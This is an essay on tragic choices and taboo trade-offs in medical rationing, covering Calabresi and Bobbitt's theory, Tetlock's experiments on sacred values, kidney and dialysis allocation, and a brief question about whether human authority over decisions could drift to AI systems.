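# Tragic choices and concealed trade-offs, from medical rationing to AI authority

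## What tragic choices and taboo trade-offs are

A tragic choice is an allocation of a scarce good, often life or safety, in which every option violates a value that the society holds fundamental. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt named the idea in their book *Tragic Choices* (1978). Most of their examples came from medical technology. This did not surprise the reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Tragic Choices* (1978), since lives are at stake there and many important innovations cannot easily reach everyone. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that societies make such allocations all the time, often in ways that hide this from themselves. Psychologists later studied why people react so badly when somebody makes the trade-off openly, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

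*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes a fictional hospital administrator named Robert. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for the hospital's other needs, such as better equipment and salaries that would attract talented doctors.

Robert's arithmetic is ordinary, since hospitals buy equipment and pay doctors, and presumably both save patients. Yet many readers feel that he should not be doing this sum at all, and people who read the story in an experiment judged him more harshly when he had thought about it for a long time.

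Johnny's life is what Tetlock and colleagues call a sacred value, one that a community treats as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary, or "secular", goods. Sacred values need not be religious. Their examples include faith in God, racial equality, and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. They note that the definition describes what a community declares, and that it may act differently. For example, most parents would call their children's health priceless but stop well short of spending everything they own on it.

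A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when someone pays for groceries or hires a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Robert's million-dollar problem is the standard case, and other examples are buying votes and paying a stranger to serve one's jail sentence. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. Tetlock and colleagues also wrote a tragic version of Robert's story, in which there is one liver and two desperately ill boys, so he can save Johnny or a six-year-old but not both. People find that version terrible, but they don't think Robert is a monster for agonizing over it.

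A tragic choice, in Calabresi and Bobbitt's sense, is a whole allocation that a society has to make, while a tragic trade-off is a single comparison. One allocation can contain both a tragic trade-off and a taboo one. Suppose a health service has too few intensive-care beds. Deciding how many beds to pay for, which Calabresi and Bobbitt call a first-order decision, is a taboo trade-off because it weighs lives against money. Deciding which patient gets the last bed, which they call a second-order decision, is a tragic trade-off because it weighs one life against another. The doctor on the ward faces only the tragic trade-off, because somebody else settled the taboo one when setting the budget.

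Communities differ in what they hold sacred. *Taboo Trade-offs*, by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock (1997), gives examples. In nineteenth-century West Africa, a respectable person could discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife, but asking the price of a millet field would have sounded ridiculous. During the American Civil War, a rich man could pay another to take his place in the army. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people run their relationships on a few distinct models, including sharing within a community and buying in a market, and that offence follows when someone applies market rules to something that belongs to the community.

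*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), a later review of the research, reports that people who are outraged by taboo trade-offs often go along with them once somebody redescribes the exchange as routine or tragic. Robert could therefore defend his choice by talking about the other children whom the new equipment will save. That description might be accurate, which is part of why the boundary between taboo and tragic trade-offs is so hard to enforce.

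### Comparisons that do damage

One explanation for the reaction to Robert is that it is hard to say how much equipment equals one boy. Some comparisons are too hard for people to settle. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, and most people don't find that it is. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some think that such cases come down to vague language or missing knowledge. Others, like Ruth Chang, argue that the options stand in a further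 relation, which she calls being "on a par".

But nobody takes offence at the question about the clarinet. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about apples and oranges, which supposedly can't be compared, though shoppers compare them every week without shame. The difficulty of a comparison can explain why people hesitate, but not why they are angry at Robert.

Tetlock and colleagues explain the anger by constitutive incommensurability. Two values are constitutively incommensurable when one of them is undermined simply by being weighed against the other. As they put it, "To compare is to destroy." Raz, for example, thought that weighing a marriage against a pay rise impoverishes the person who does it. Similarly, someone who can say how much money they would give up a friend for has already shown that they were not much of a friend. On this view, Robert did wrong by deliberating at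 all, so choosing Johnny in the end would not fully clear him.

Not everyone accepts that some goods are incomparable in this way, and the best-known critic is Chang. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. As she reconstructs Raz's argument, friends refuse and resent such offers, and the refusal expresses a high regard for friendship. Raz concludes that this regard must rest on the belief that friendship and money cannot be compared at all, because people who merely believed friendship was worth more than money should be glad to buy a friend for $99.99. Anyone without the belief that the two are incomparable cannot have friends, although Raz adds that such a person makes no mistake and may live well in other ways.

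Chang has several replies. The simplest is that she can judge her friendship with Eve to be worth more than a dollar and surely still be Eve's friend, since a real friend would have to think so. She also observes that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship cannot be measured against money, then money cannot be measured against friendship. Incomparability therefore treats the two alike, which makes it an odd way to honour friendship. She suggests that people who call a friendship beyond price mean that it is vastly better than anything money buys. Philosophers have mistaken this "emphatic comparability" for a failure to compare.

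The dollar argument looks strong, but it does less damage to the psychological account than one might expect, because Chang grants for the sake of argument that refusal and indignation are part of friendship. A person can believe that lives are worth far more than money and still be appalled when an official calculates how much more. Tetlock and colleagues need only that reaction, because their claim is about what communities forbid, and a community can forbid a comparison that people are able to make.

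Raz also noticed that people accept some exchanges indirectly that they would refuse if offered directly. People who would never take cash to end a friendship will move to a distant city for a better-paid job and let the friendship lapse. Most would refuse a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. They would not take money to let a sailor die in a sunken submarine, but they would limit how much they spend to rescue him. Raz's explanation is that work and friends compete legitimately in a complicated life, while someone who takes cash to end a friendship shows that the friend was for sale. What people give up and gain may be much the same in both cases.

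### Secrecy, misdescription and dispersal

Calabresi used to put a similar puzzle to his students. In a passage from 1985 that Futility Closet reprinted as *The Evil Deity* (2010), he describes a deity who offers society any gift it likes, as long as it doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refuse, shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asks how this gift differs from the car, which at the time killed about 55,000 people a year.

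The puzzle shows how large a loss people can tolerate when nobody has asked them to agree to it. It does not prove that openness alone turns an acceptable bargain into a monstrous one, because the two cases differ in other ways. Drivers have some control over their own risk, cars carry people to hospital, and killing someone on purpose is worse than building a road on which someone will die.

Officials who must make taboo trade-offs also have good reason to want them kept quiet. Concealment here means any practice that keeps a trade-off from public view, and it takes three forms.

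The simplest way to conceal a trade-off is to make it in secret. Robert could take Johnny's case to a committee that meets in private and publishes nothing. Fiske and Tetlock point out that most of the public has never heard of the committees that allocate organs or decide how much to spend on making travel and work safer. When these committees do issue statements, outsiders can rarely tell from them how the members weighed one value against another.

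Misdescription leaves the decision visible but calls it something else. Robert might announce that a transplant would not help Johnny, or he might say something warm about putting patients first. Fiske and Tetlock's example of such warm language is the claim that the American workplace safety agency "would never put a price tag on life", when its regulators have to weigh deaths at work against the burden on business. *Moral Principles and Legal Practice* (Francis, 2002), a review of a book by the physician and lawyer David Orentlicher, describes how doctors may deny life-sustaining treatment as "futile". The word suggests that the treatment would not work, and it can take the place of a public decision to ration scarce resources.

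Dispersal spreads a decision across so many people that nobody seems to make it. The hospital's board caps the surgery budget, a department head turns the cap into a number of transplants, and a surgeon who knows that number judges Johnny a marginal candidate. Each makes a sensible decision about something else, and Johnny dies without anyone having weighed his life against a million dollars.

Calabresi thought that, roughly speaking, accident law sets a price for life and limb through thousands of verdicts, without anyone choosing that price. A jury decides what one injured person should receive, and manufacturers learn roughly what injuries will cost them and spend on safety accordingly. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, he says that tort law prices lives while avoiding the moral harm of doing so "obviously and directly". Litigation is very expensive, and he thinks part of the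 expense pays for that indirectness. Legislators can also disperse a decision. Fiske and Tetlock describe parties that expect to alternate in power and tacitly agree to leave the worst trade-offs to judges and regulators, so that neither party has to answer for them.

None of this requires lying, which means asserting what one believes to be false. A committee that meets in private may assert nothing. In the dispersed version of Johnny's case, everything the board, the department head and the surgeon say could be true. Misdescription comes closest to lying and sometimes is lying, but an appeal to "long-term prosperity" is too vague to be false, and a doctor who calls a treatment futile may well believe it.

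Ignorance differs from concealment, in which someone can see the trade-off and a practice keeps others from seeing it. Often nobody sees the trade-off at all. Fiske, who worked among the Moose of Burkina Faso, reports that elders decide when to plant and which field to work, while responsibility for the labour is shared. An economist could describe this as a choice between hierarchy and sharing, but the farmers take it as common sense and, according to Fiske and Tetlock, rarely perceive any conflict.

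Dispersal makes this line hard to draw in practice, because each participant may know only part of what the whole arrangement does. An arrangement can also outlast the people who understood its purpose. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what particular people knew, which can't be inferred from the outcome alone.

### Formal and real authority

Concealment raises the question of who actually made a decision. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. In one of the paper's examples, an outside member of a thesis jury first sees the finished thesis shortly before the examination. The jury has the right to reject it, but by then there is usually no time to do anything except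 approve, so the student and the supervisor have in effect already decided.

Their model explains why this happens even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them bad enough that picking blind would be foolish. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided that their interests overlap at least a little, because the proposal is a better bet than her own guess. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

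(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If an overloaded manager looks into one proposal in ten, and her staff have researched nine in ten, the staff settle 81 percent of cases, even though she has all the formal authority and can overrule anyone. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency and splitting control among several superiors have the same effect as overload.

They don't regard this as a scandal. Subordinates who expect to get their way take more initiative, which may benefit their superior. A practice is concealment when it leads outsiders to believe that the person who signs also decides, and someone inside knows otherwise. The thesis jury isn't concealment if everyone involved knows how it works.

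The same reasoning applies when the subordinate is a machine. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements uses Aghion and Tirole's theory to argue that an AI system that sets out the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The paper's experiments measure how far changes in the instructions can move a system's recommendations, so they don't establish that managers have lost control.

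Many people would probably say that humans should make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison, however much time or money a machine might save. They may not mean this strictly. But if they mean it the way they mean that a child's life has no price, then human authority is a sacred value, and a minister who openly offered to trade it for shorter queues would be in Robert's position. A minister might never have to make that offer, though, because people could keep the right to decide while losing control over the decisions. Could a society give up human authority over important decisions the way it rations lives, without anyone saying so?

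## Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory of how societies allocate tragic losses

A society does not escape tragic choices by getting richer. Kirkus Reviews opened its review of *Tragic Choices* by arguing that scarcity is relative, and that a society is likely to face more of it as it gets better at producing new goods through technology. Donor livers, for example, became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. From then on, patients who died waiting for a liver might have been saved, and somebody had to decide who would get the available ones.

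Calabresi came to the subject from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he took the main goal of that law to be reducing the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents, with justice as a constraint, as Hackney recounts in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014). Calabresi later wrote that a great gain in years of life for the very rich would be no gain if it meant brutalizing and shortening the lives of the very poor, even if total years of life rose. Someone who believes this can't choose between allocations just by counting the years of life each saves.

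Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), writing about donated kidneys, find two goals for policy in Calabresi and Bobbitt's analysis: to limit the tragedy, and to deal with whatever remains in the least offensive way. They match efficiency to the first goal and equality to the second, and add that no policy can fully satisfy both. Suppose a kidney would last twenty years in a 30-year-old woman who joined the waiting list last month, and eight years in a 65-year-old man who has waited about six years. Giving it to her would save more life but disregard his place in the queue.

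A society can make an allocation less offensive by making it fairer or by ensuring that fewer people notice it. The second is often easier.

### How much, and for whom

The split between first-order and second-order decisions explains much of how societies allocate tragic losses. Suppose a region has 100 patients with kidney failure and 60 dialysis machines, each of which can keep one patient alive. (Hospitals have rationed dialysis in practice.) The health ministry made the first-order decision years ago, when it bought 60 machines. The doctors now make the second-order decision, which is who gets to use them.

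They could do it candidly, by recording that all 100 patients would benefit and that 40 will die because there are no machines for them. Recorded need is then 100 and the recorded shortage is 40, so a journalist can ask the minister about the shortage.

Or they could class 40 of the patients as unsuitable. One is rather old, another has diabetes, and another lives alone and might not keep to the diet. Recorded need is now 60, and the region has 60 machines, so the shortage no longer appears in the figures. The same 40 people die, but the official reason is that dialysis was wrong for them, so the minister doesn't have to explain a shortage.

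Some of the 40 may really have been unsuitable, which makes the label hard to challenge. If dialysis would have failed in 15 of them, the real need was 85 and the real shortage 25, but no one can tell the 15 from the 25 using the register. The doctors may not be sure themselves. The figures also affect the next first-order decision, because a ministry that plans from recorded need will see that 60 machines met a need for 60 and will have no reason to buy more.

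Splitting the decision hides the scarcity because neither side has to face all of it. Ministry officials see a budget but no patients, and to staff on the ward the number 60 seems much like a natural limit.

An outsider could still detect this by watching what happens when the supply changes. If a charity gives the region 20 more machines, and the number of patients labelled unsuitable drops from 40 to 20 although nobody's health has changed, then the label depended on the supply. With *N* patients and *M* machines, a label that merely hides the shortage will always cover *N* − *M* people, while a purely medical one will cover the same number whatever *M* is. Moving the threshold can be a defensible way to ration, since it gives scarce machines to the patients who will gain most, but it is misleading to call the patients left out "unsuitable".

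Real doctors also use criteria that could serve this purpose. *If you can't comply with dialysis* (2012), a study of Australian kidney specialists, examined how they judged whether Indigenous patients were suitable for a transplant. Many relied on "compliance", meaning how well a patient followed treatment, though they had no good definition of it and were unsure whether compliance on dialysis predicted compliance after a transplant. The scarcity of organs affected how they approached the risk of failure, and some were reluctant to refer these patients at all. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* (2026) finds little evidence that adherence before a transplant predicts results after it. One option it considers is to stop excluding people on this ground, though it acknowledges that doing so could reduce the total benefit from the available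 kidneys.

The specialists seem to have been sincerely worried about wasting kidneys, though they might have worried less if more had been available. But calling a criterion medical gives it unusual authority with the public. In the interviews reported in *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* (2015), participants generally wanted organs to be allocated by medical criteria. One thought that the public couldn't make good decisions of this sort and that scientists should be "guided by numbers and science".

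### Markets

Calabresi and Bobbitt considered markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom as ways of making these decisions. According to Kirkus Reviews, they showed that each was untenable.

A market would sell the 60 places to the highest bidders. It protects freedom of choice, since patients decide for themselves what treatment is worth to them and no official ranks anybody. High prices might also increase the supply of machines, so a market can settle the first-order decision as well as the second-order one. But it clearly violates equality, because patients live or die according to their wealth. It also puts lives up for sale, which is a taboo trade-off.

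Markets also conceal the patients who go without treatment. At the price where exactly 60 patients buy dialysis, demand equals supply, so in the economist's sense there is no shortage. The other 40 are not counted because they did not demand dialysis at that price. This hides them in the same way the doctors hid patients by calling them "unsuitable", and the outcome is just as bad for them.

Havighurst and King (1986), in *Liver Transplantation in Massachusetts*, note that society usually lets markets allocate ordinary goods, and that a choice starts to look tragic when it carries a highly visible risk that someone will die.

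A government can make a market less offensive, for example by giving every patient the same number of vouchers to bid with, so that wealth no longer determines who lives. But if all 100 patients want to live and bid all their vouchers, they tie, and someone still has to break the tie.

Manipulated markets can also return to roughly the outcomes they were meant to change. Hackney describes an example from Calabresi's later work on car insurance. Calabresi supposes, for argument's sake, that accident rates differ between racial groups and that the law forbids insurers to set premiums by race. Profit-maximizing insurers will look for other predictors of the same risk, such as a habit of playing a certain kind of music loudly. Premiums could end up much as they would have been without the law. Society might feel better about them, while the drivers who pay more might suspect that nothing has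 changed. Calabresi thought that ambivalence about such groups often pushes people into "subterfuge and wishful thinking".

### Accountable political bodies

A legislature or a ministry could choose the patients, or at least publish the rule for choosing them. This protects democratic control, because the people who decide have to give reasons and can lose office. It also requires the state to announce whom it will let die and how much money it saves by doing so, which elected officials have every incentive to avoid.

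Massachusetts came close to having to make such a choice openly in the early 1980s. Jamie Fiske was a Massachusetts baby dying of a liver disease, and her father's national appeal led to a transplant in Minnesota in November 1982. Several Boston hospitals then wanted to offer the operation, but they needed the state's approval. Insurers were struggling to keep calling the procedure experimental. Havighurst and King report that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, which had insured the Fiskes, hoped the state would "take the heat", either for refusing the service or for the higher premiums needed to pay for it.

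The state appointed a task force, made up mostly of scientists, and asked it whether such programmes should be "encouraged or permitted". In its May 1983 report, the task force estimated an average cost of $238,800 for each patient who survived for a year, and it was frank about the estimate's weaknesses. Havighurst and King call the report's completeness and candour on costs unprecedented.

The task force said, though, that it was "not legitimately constituted" to answer whether society should pay that sum, and it asked the state's health commissioner to appoint a more representative body. In the meantime, it recommended that hospitals do transplants within their existing revenue ceilings, with no additional money.

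This recommendation was a first-order decision that looked like an accounting rule. As Havighurst and King explain, a hospital that earned money from a transplant would have had to earn less from its other patients, so even a patient whose insurer would pay might not have found a hospital willing to operate. A hospital could also have found the money by cutting another service, without anyone having to say which patients would lose as a result.

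The task force's motives seem decent. Its members thought scientists should not make a moral choice on everyone's behalf, and it is hard to disagree. But an accountable body can disclose every number and still leave the value judgment to others.

### Lotteries and custom

A lottery would give each of the 100 patients a 60 percent chance. It protects equality only in the barest sense, and nobody has to judge what anyone's life is worth. It is inefficient, because a patient who will soon die of cancer has the same chance as one who could live on dialysis for decades.

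A lottery hides the shortage less than any other method, since everyone can count the 40 losers. But it can hide the judgement that everyone in the draw has an equal claim. *One and done?* (2012) makes this objection about patients who need another transplant. It argues that a draw is fair only among people who are equally deserving, and that without agreement that they are, it "merely masks difficult choices", even though people treat lotteries and waiting lists as neutral. A lottery gives somebody whose first kidney failed the same chance as somebody who never got one, without anyone having to argue that their claims are equal.

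Fumagalli (2021) argues in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* that the usual arguments for lotteries justify them in fewer cases than their supporters think, and that decision-makers should typically give the resource directly to whoever has the strongest claim. A more modest proposal is to use lotteries only when other considerations do not settle the choice, which *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources* (2025) explores for public spending on drugs for rare diseases. That seems sensible, but it brings back the original problem, because somebody must first decide which claims are tied.

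Under custom, people follow the rule they have always followed, as when a ship's crew puts women and children into the lifeboats first. This protects social peace, since nobody now alive chose the rule and nobody has to defend it, but it offends those whom tradition ranks low. Custom also hides the trade-off more than any other method, because people who follow it, like the farmers in Burkina Faso, may not notice that they are choosing. It works poorly for new technology, such as dialysis machines, because no tradition exists for allocating it when it first appears.

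### Aresponsible agencies

Calabresi and Bobbitt called bodies such as juries, which decide without having to give reasons or answer to voters, "aresponsible agencies". They are not responsible to the public as a minister is, but they are not irresponsible in the ordinary sense either, since jurors may take their work very seriously.

Twelve local citizens might hear about each dialysis patient and pick 60. They can treat every patient as a particular person, with a family and a history, which a formula can't do. Because they announce no rule, the state never declares that the old matter less than the young, and society can still publicly hold both values. But similar patients may meet different fates, and a patient who loses will never learn whether the jurors held his age, race or drinking against him. An aresponsible agency like this hides the standard itself, sometimes even from the jurors,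 who can agree on a name for twelve different reasons.

American transplant medicine had published rules but, somewhat like a jury system, left some decisions to individual judgment. In *The Ethics of Organ Allocation*, a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, Davis and Wolitz explain that a computer ranks the candidates for each organ under national criteria, but individual clinicians decide who joins the list, who leaves it, and whether to accept an organ for a patient. The parallel with a jury is loose because clinicians answer to professional standards. Still, a patient whom no doctor puts on the list never appears in the ranking. Davis and Wolitz quote some critics who see the resulting differences between transplant centres as a flaw that could subvert the system's principles.

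Calabresi and Bobbitt rejected the pure methods and turned to mixtures. For example, a ministry might set the budget, doctors screen the patients, and a lottery choose among those who pass. This spreads out the decision, as in Johnny's hospital, and leaves more places where a value judgement can go unnoticed.

### Why a method wears out

Mixtures of methods don't last either. As Kirkus Reviews summarizes the book's conclusion, the most common pattern is a cycle in which people challenge an accepted method on the basis of their values, society reforms it, and other challenges then overtake the reform. Societies reduce the impact of tragic choices by constantly tinkering with their methods.

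Suppose the region in the dialysis example starts with a jury, and everyone is content for a few years. Then a researcher goes through the records and finds that married churchgoers were chosen suspiciously often. The region switches to a lottery, which treats patients equally but gives a machine to a man with six weeks to live while a young mother goes without. After an outcry, a medical committee takes over and ranks patients by how long they are likely to survive. Poor patients score lower because their health is worse, so the committee has been quietly favoring the rich. When this is discovered, someone proposes going back to a jury.

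Each method loses credibility once it has run long enough for people to see from its record which value it sacrifices. Each reform is a real improvement by the standard of the latest complaint. People in this region can therefore keep returning to the same methods without being foolish or forgetful.

But methods might lose support without anybody uncovering a hidden value. In one experiment from *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), participants rated several allocation principles either with or without scarcity. Scarcity lowered the ratings of every principle, by amounts ranging from 0.62 standard deviations for giving priority to the most serious condition to 0.97 for going in order. These effects are large, even though participants had learned nothing discreditable about the principles. Perhaps people dislike any rule once it has to leave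 somebody out.

Another explanation is more philosophical. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) argues that several values matter in allocating health care, including maximizing health and giving to those in need, and that these values don't always determine a single best distribution. If several allocations are about equally defensible, a society could move between them for fairly minor reasons, such as a new committee chair.

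A series of reforms is consistent with all three explanations, but concealment is important only in Calabresi and Bobbitt's. The reforms alone therefore can't show that concealment was involved.

### The kidney test

Kidney allocation in the United States is a good test of the idea of a cycle because the rules are public and the people who write them explain their reasons. The need is also severe. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) reports that more than 110,000 Americans are waiting for an organ of some kind and that 17 of them die each day.

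For years, the system leaned towards equality. Davis and Wolitz describe waiting time as often the most important criterion for kidneys, while medical urgency mattered much less than for hearts or livers. Other criteria made up for biological bad luck. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, for instance, were given some advantage because they might otherwise never receive one. *International Principles of Deceased Donor Organ Allocation* (2013) even equated justice with giving kidneys to those who had waited longest.

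A queue can waste kidneys, however, because one that would last for decades may go to someone with a few years to live. Hoffmaster and Hooker report that the national committee in charge of the rules had spent almost a decade trying to revise them to recover efficiency, by making transplanted kidneys last longer and their recipients live longer. They thought the committee was floundering because it kept trying to "balance" the two values, a metaphor that doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

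They proposed compromise instead, in two forms. A single set of rules can give something to each value, and a series of rules can favour equality for a while and then efficiency. On this view, a cycle is a reasonable way to honour two obligations that nobody can meet at once. As the best example, they chose a proposal by Ross and colleagues called Equal Opportunity Supplemented by Fair Innings. (The "fair innings" idea is that everyone should have a chance at a full lifespan, so the young have a stronger claim.)

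Compromising over time is awkward when lives are at stake. Two children can take turns choosing the family film because both will be there next week, but a patient who dies while the rules favour efficiency does not benefit when the rules shift back.

The new system took effect in December 2014 and moved in the direction Hoffmaster and Hooker would have expected. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) describes how it works now. Each donated kidney has a quality index, on which lower scores are better, and each adult candidate has a score for how long they are likely to survive after a transplant. Candidates in the best fifth for survival receive extra priority for kidneys in the best fifth for quality.

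So the United States moved from equality towards efficiency, but not very far. Six months into the reform, candidates in the favoured fifth were receiving about 20 transplants per 100 patient-years of active waiting, against 17 for everyone else. Engen and Barletta call the extra priority mild, and candidates still earn points for waiting time.

If Calabresi and Bobbitt are right, people should have complained about the values that the new rules neglect. Some have, and the clearest cases involve children. Anyone who joins the list before turning eighteen gets preferential access to the better kidneys. After the 2014 reform, transplant rates rose for children overall but fell from 117.9 to 95.8 per 100 person-years for those under five. Children under six now wait a median of 4.22 years, about twice as long as those aged eleven to seventeen, although Engen and Barletta cite ample evidence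 that the youngest suffer most from kidney failure.

Patients get the priority for children only if they join the list before they turn eighteen, and when they join depends partly on their doctors. A patient who joins at seventeen has a 49.6 percent chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within three years, compared with 21.6 percent for one who joins at eighteen. Engen and Barletta cite a count of 2,417 people between 2001 and 2022 who began dialysis as children but joined too late for the priority. They also cite a finding that children treated at for-profit dialysis centres were 21 percent less likely to get on the list than those at non-profit ones.

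The age limit was always public. It is clear, easy to check, and matches the age at which Americans can vote. But consistent with Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory, people borrowed the limit from the rest of the law, and it took years of records to show how it affected patients on either side of it.

The next reform is harder to predict. One option is a sliding scale, such as India's, which gives three extra points to children under six, two to those aged six to eleven and one to adolescents. Engen and Barletta consider a version that starts high for infants and falls to zero at age twenty-five. Equality and efficiency both favour giving priority to the youngest children, since they now wait longest and their transplants last longest. For young adults the two values conflict, because people of that age lose transplanted kidneys at the highest rate, and any priority for them would disadvantage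 older adults. Engen and Barletta think extending priority to young adults would probably fail on legal and ethical grounds. Nobody in this debate is calling for a return to allocation by waiting time alone.

The kidney record therefore shows one modest shift and several complaints that don't all favor the same change. The official principle is still that justice and utility must be balanced, the idea that Hoffmaster and Hooker blamed in 2013 for the deadlock.

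This case supports Calabresi and Bobbitt's claim about concealment less well than their claim about cycling. The committee debated equality and efficiency in those terms and published the result. Kidneys may be unusual, since no minister sets their number in a budget and people can blame the shortage on nature. But the shortage is only partly natural, because the supply also depends on the laws about obtaining organs, including a ban on selling them. The remaining concealment seems to be mostly in the decisions about who gets on the list, which are made before the published rules apply.

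### Does the theory predict anything?

Kirkus Reviews complained in 1978 that the book had no theoretical framework for the tension between values and the instruments meant to serve them. The reviewer also wanted it to ask, as the social critic Ivan Illich had, whether a society should reject some technologies because they create scarcity and inequality. The question is fair, but in the dialysis case, a region that refused to buy any machines would treat its 100 patients equally only by letting all of them die.

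Havighurst and King raise a deeper doubt about whether "society" has to make a single choice at all, as the Massachusetts task force and everyone else in the episode assumed. People could instead choose between insurance that covers transplants and cheaper insurance that doesn't, and no committee would have to decide for everyone. They admit that it is unclear whether private choices could ration expensive treatments effectively, or whether voters would tolerate it. Calabresi and Bobbitt could answer that spreading a tragic choice across a million insurance contracts doesn't remove it, since a baby whose parents bought the cheaper policy would still appear on television.

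The complaint about the missing framework is the most serious. Evidence should be able to disprove a theory of cycles, but this one is hard to disprove because it explains any change in method as the cycle turning and any lack of change as hidden values that have not come out yet. The theory doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts or predict which value will prevail next.

Cycles are also too easy to see when policy can swing between only two values. If a coin toss decided whether each reform favoured equality or efficiency, the first reform after a rule favouring equality would look like the start of a cycle half the time. Four reforms in perfect alternation would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce them only one time in sixteen. American kidney policy has had one clear swing, which is weak evidence of a cycle.

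Two claims in the theory can be tested properly. The first is that second-order labels hide first-order scarcity. If they do, the number of "unsuitable" patients should fall when the supply rises, even though the patients are no healthier, and anyone with hospital records from before and after an expansion could check this. The second is that openness is unstable. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (2025) takes roughly the opposite view. It argues that the present hybrid rules risk losing legitimacy because they lack a clear justification, and it proposes an explicit rule that would maximize expected survival within stated limits. If a country kept such a rule for decades, with organs still scarce and patients broadly accepting it, an important part of Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory would be wrong.

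## Experiments on how people judge taboo trade-offs and how officials avoid them

Calabresi and Bobbitt assume that people can't bear to watch a tragic allocation for long. This is hard to test with historical cases, because a policy can lose support for many reasons. In the 1990s, Philip Tetlock and other psychologists began to test the reaction directly by describing trade-offs to people and asking how angry they felt.

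### What people refuse to see sold

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups that ranged from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. Ninety had views consistent enough to classify: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students considered five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, organs for transplant, the right to a jury trial and adoption rights for orphans. They used seven-point scales to rate whether the law should allow each purchase, how it made them feel, and what they thought of anyone who would permit it.

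The researchers combined the answers into a measure of moral outrage, covering harsh judgements of character, anger, and a wish to punish or shun. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians barely reacted to either kind, while the socialists disliked even the routine purchases. Liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for medical care and legal defence.

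Twelve libertarians are too few to support strong conclusions. But they presumably find it no easier than anyone else to put a dollar value on a vote, so that difficulty is unlikely to explain why they stayed calm and the others didn't.

Students also judged a student official who refused to oppose funding for a campus group after it invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. Those who were more outraged by the taboo purchases tended to judge the official more harshly, although the correlations were modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. An official can apparently lose standing by failing to condemn a taboo trade-off that someone else proposed.

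Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that people who had merely thought about a taboo trade-off would try to reaffirm their values, which they called "moral cleansing". They asked the students to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposition that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half got this request before reading the list of purchases and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 for those asked beforehand and 5.6 for those asked afterwards. The order made no difference to libertarians, who thought the market a good idea, or to socialists, who were keen to stop it either way. Reading the list may have made students more willing because they felt contaminated, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also simply have convinced them that people who wanted to sell babies were a political force worth opposing.

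### The administrator who thought too long

In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of the story of Robert, the hospital administrator. Robert chose either between Johnny's transplant and $1,000,000 for the hospital's other needs, or between Johnny and another sick boy. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. Then he either saved Johnny or didn't. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

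| Robert's options and choice | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money: he funds the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or the money: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

When Robert had to choose between Johnny's life and money, readers judged him mainly by his choice. They also judged him more harshly for hesitating, especially when he went on to save Johnny, as they wanted. Saving Johnny after long thought drew more than twice as much outrage as saving him at once. It also drew slightly more outrage than thinking for a long time and then letting Johnny die so that another boy could live.

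In the tragic version, participants were about a point less outraged when Robert thought for a long time, whichever boy he saved. They seem to have taken his slowness as respect for what was at stake.

Readers also said whether they would dismiss Robert, punish him, or end a friendship with him. They were most punitive when he deliberated at length and then chose the hospital. The typical reader thought badly of Robert, but punitiveness in the money versions averaged only 3.01, below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.67 in the versions with two boys.

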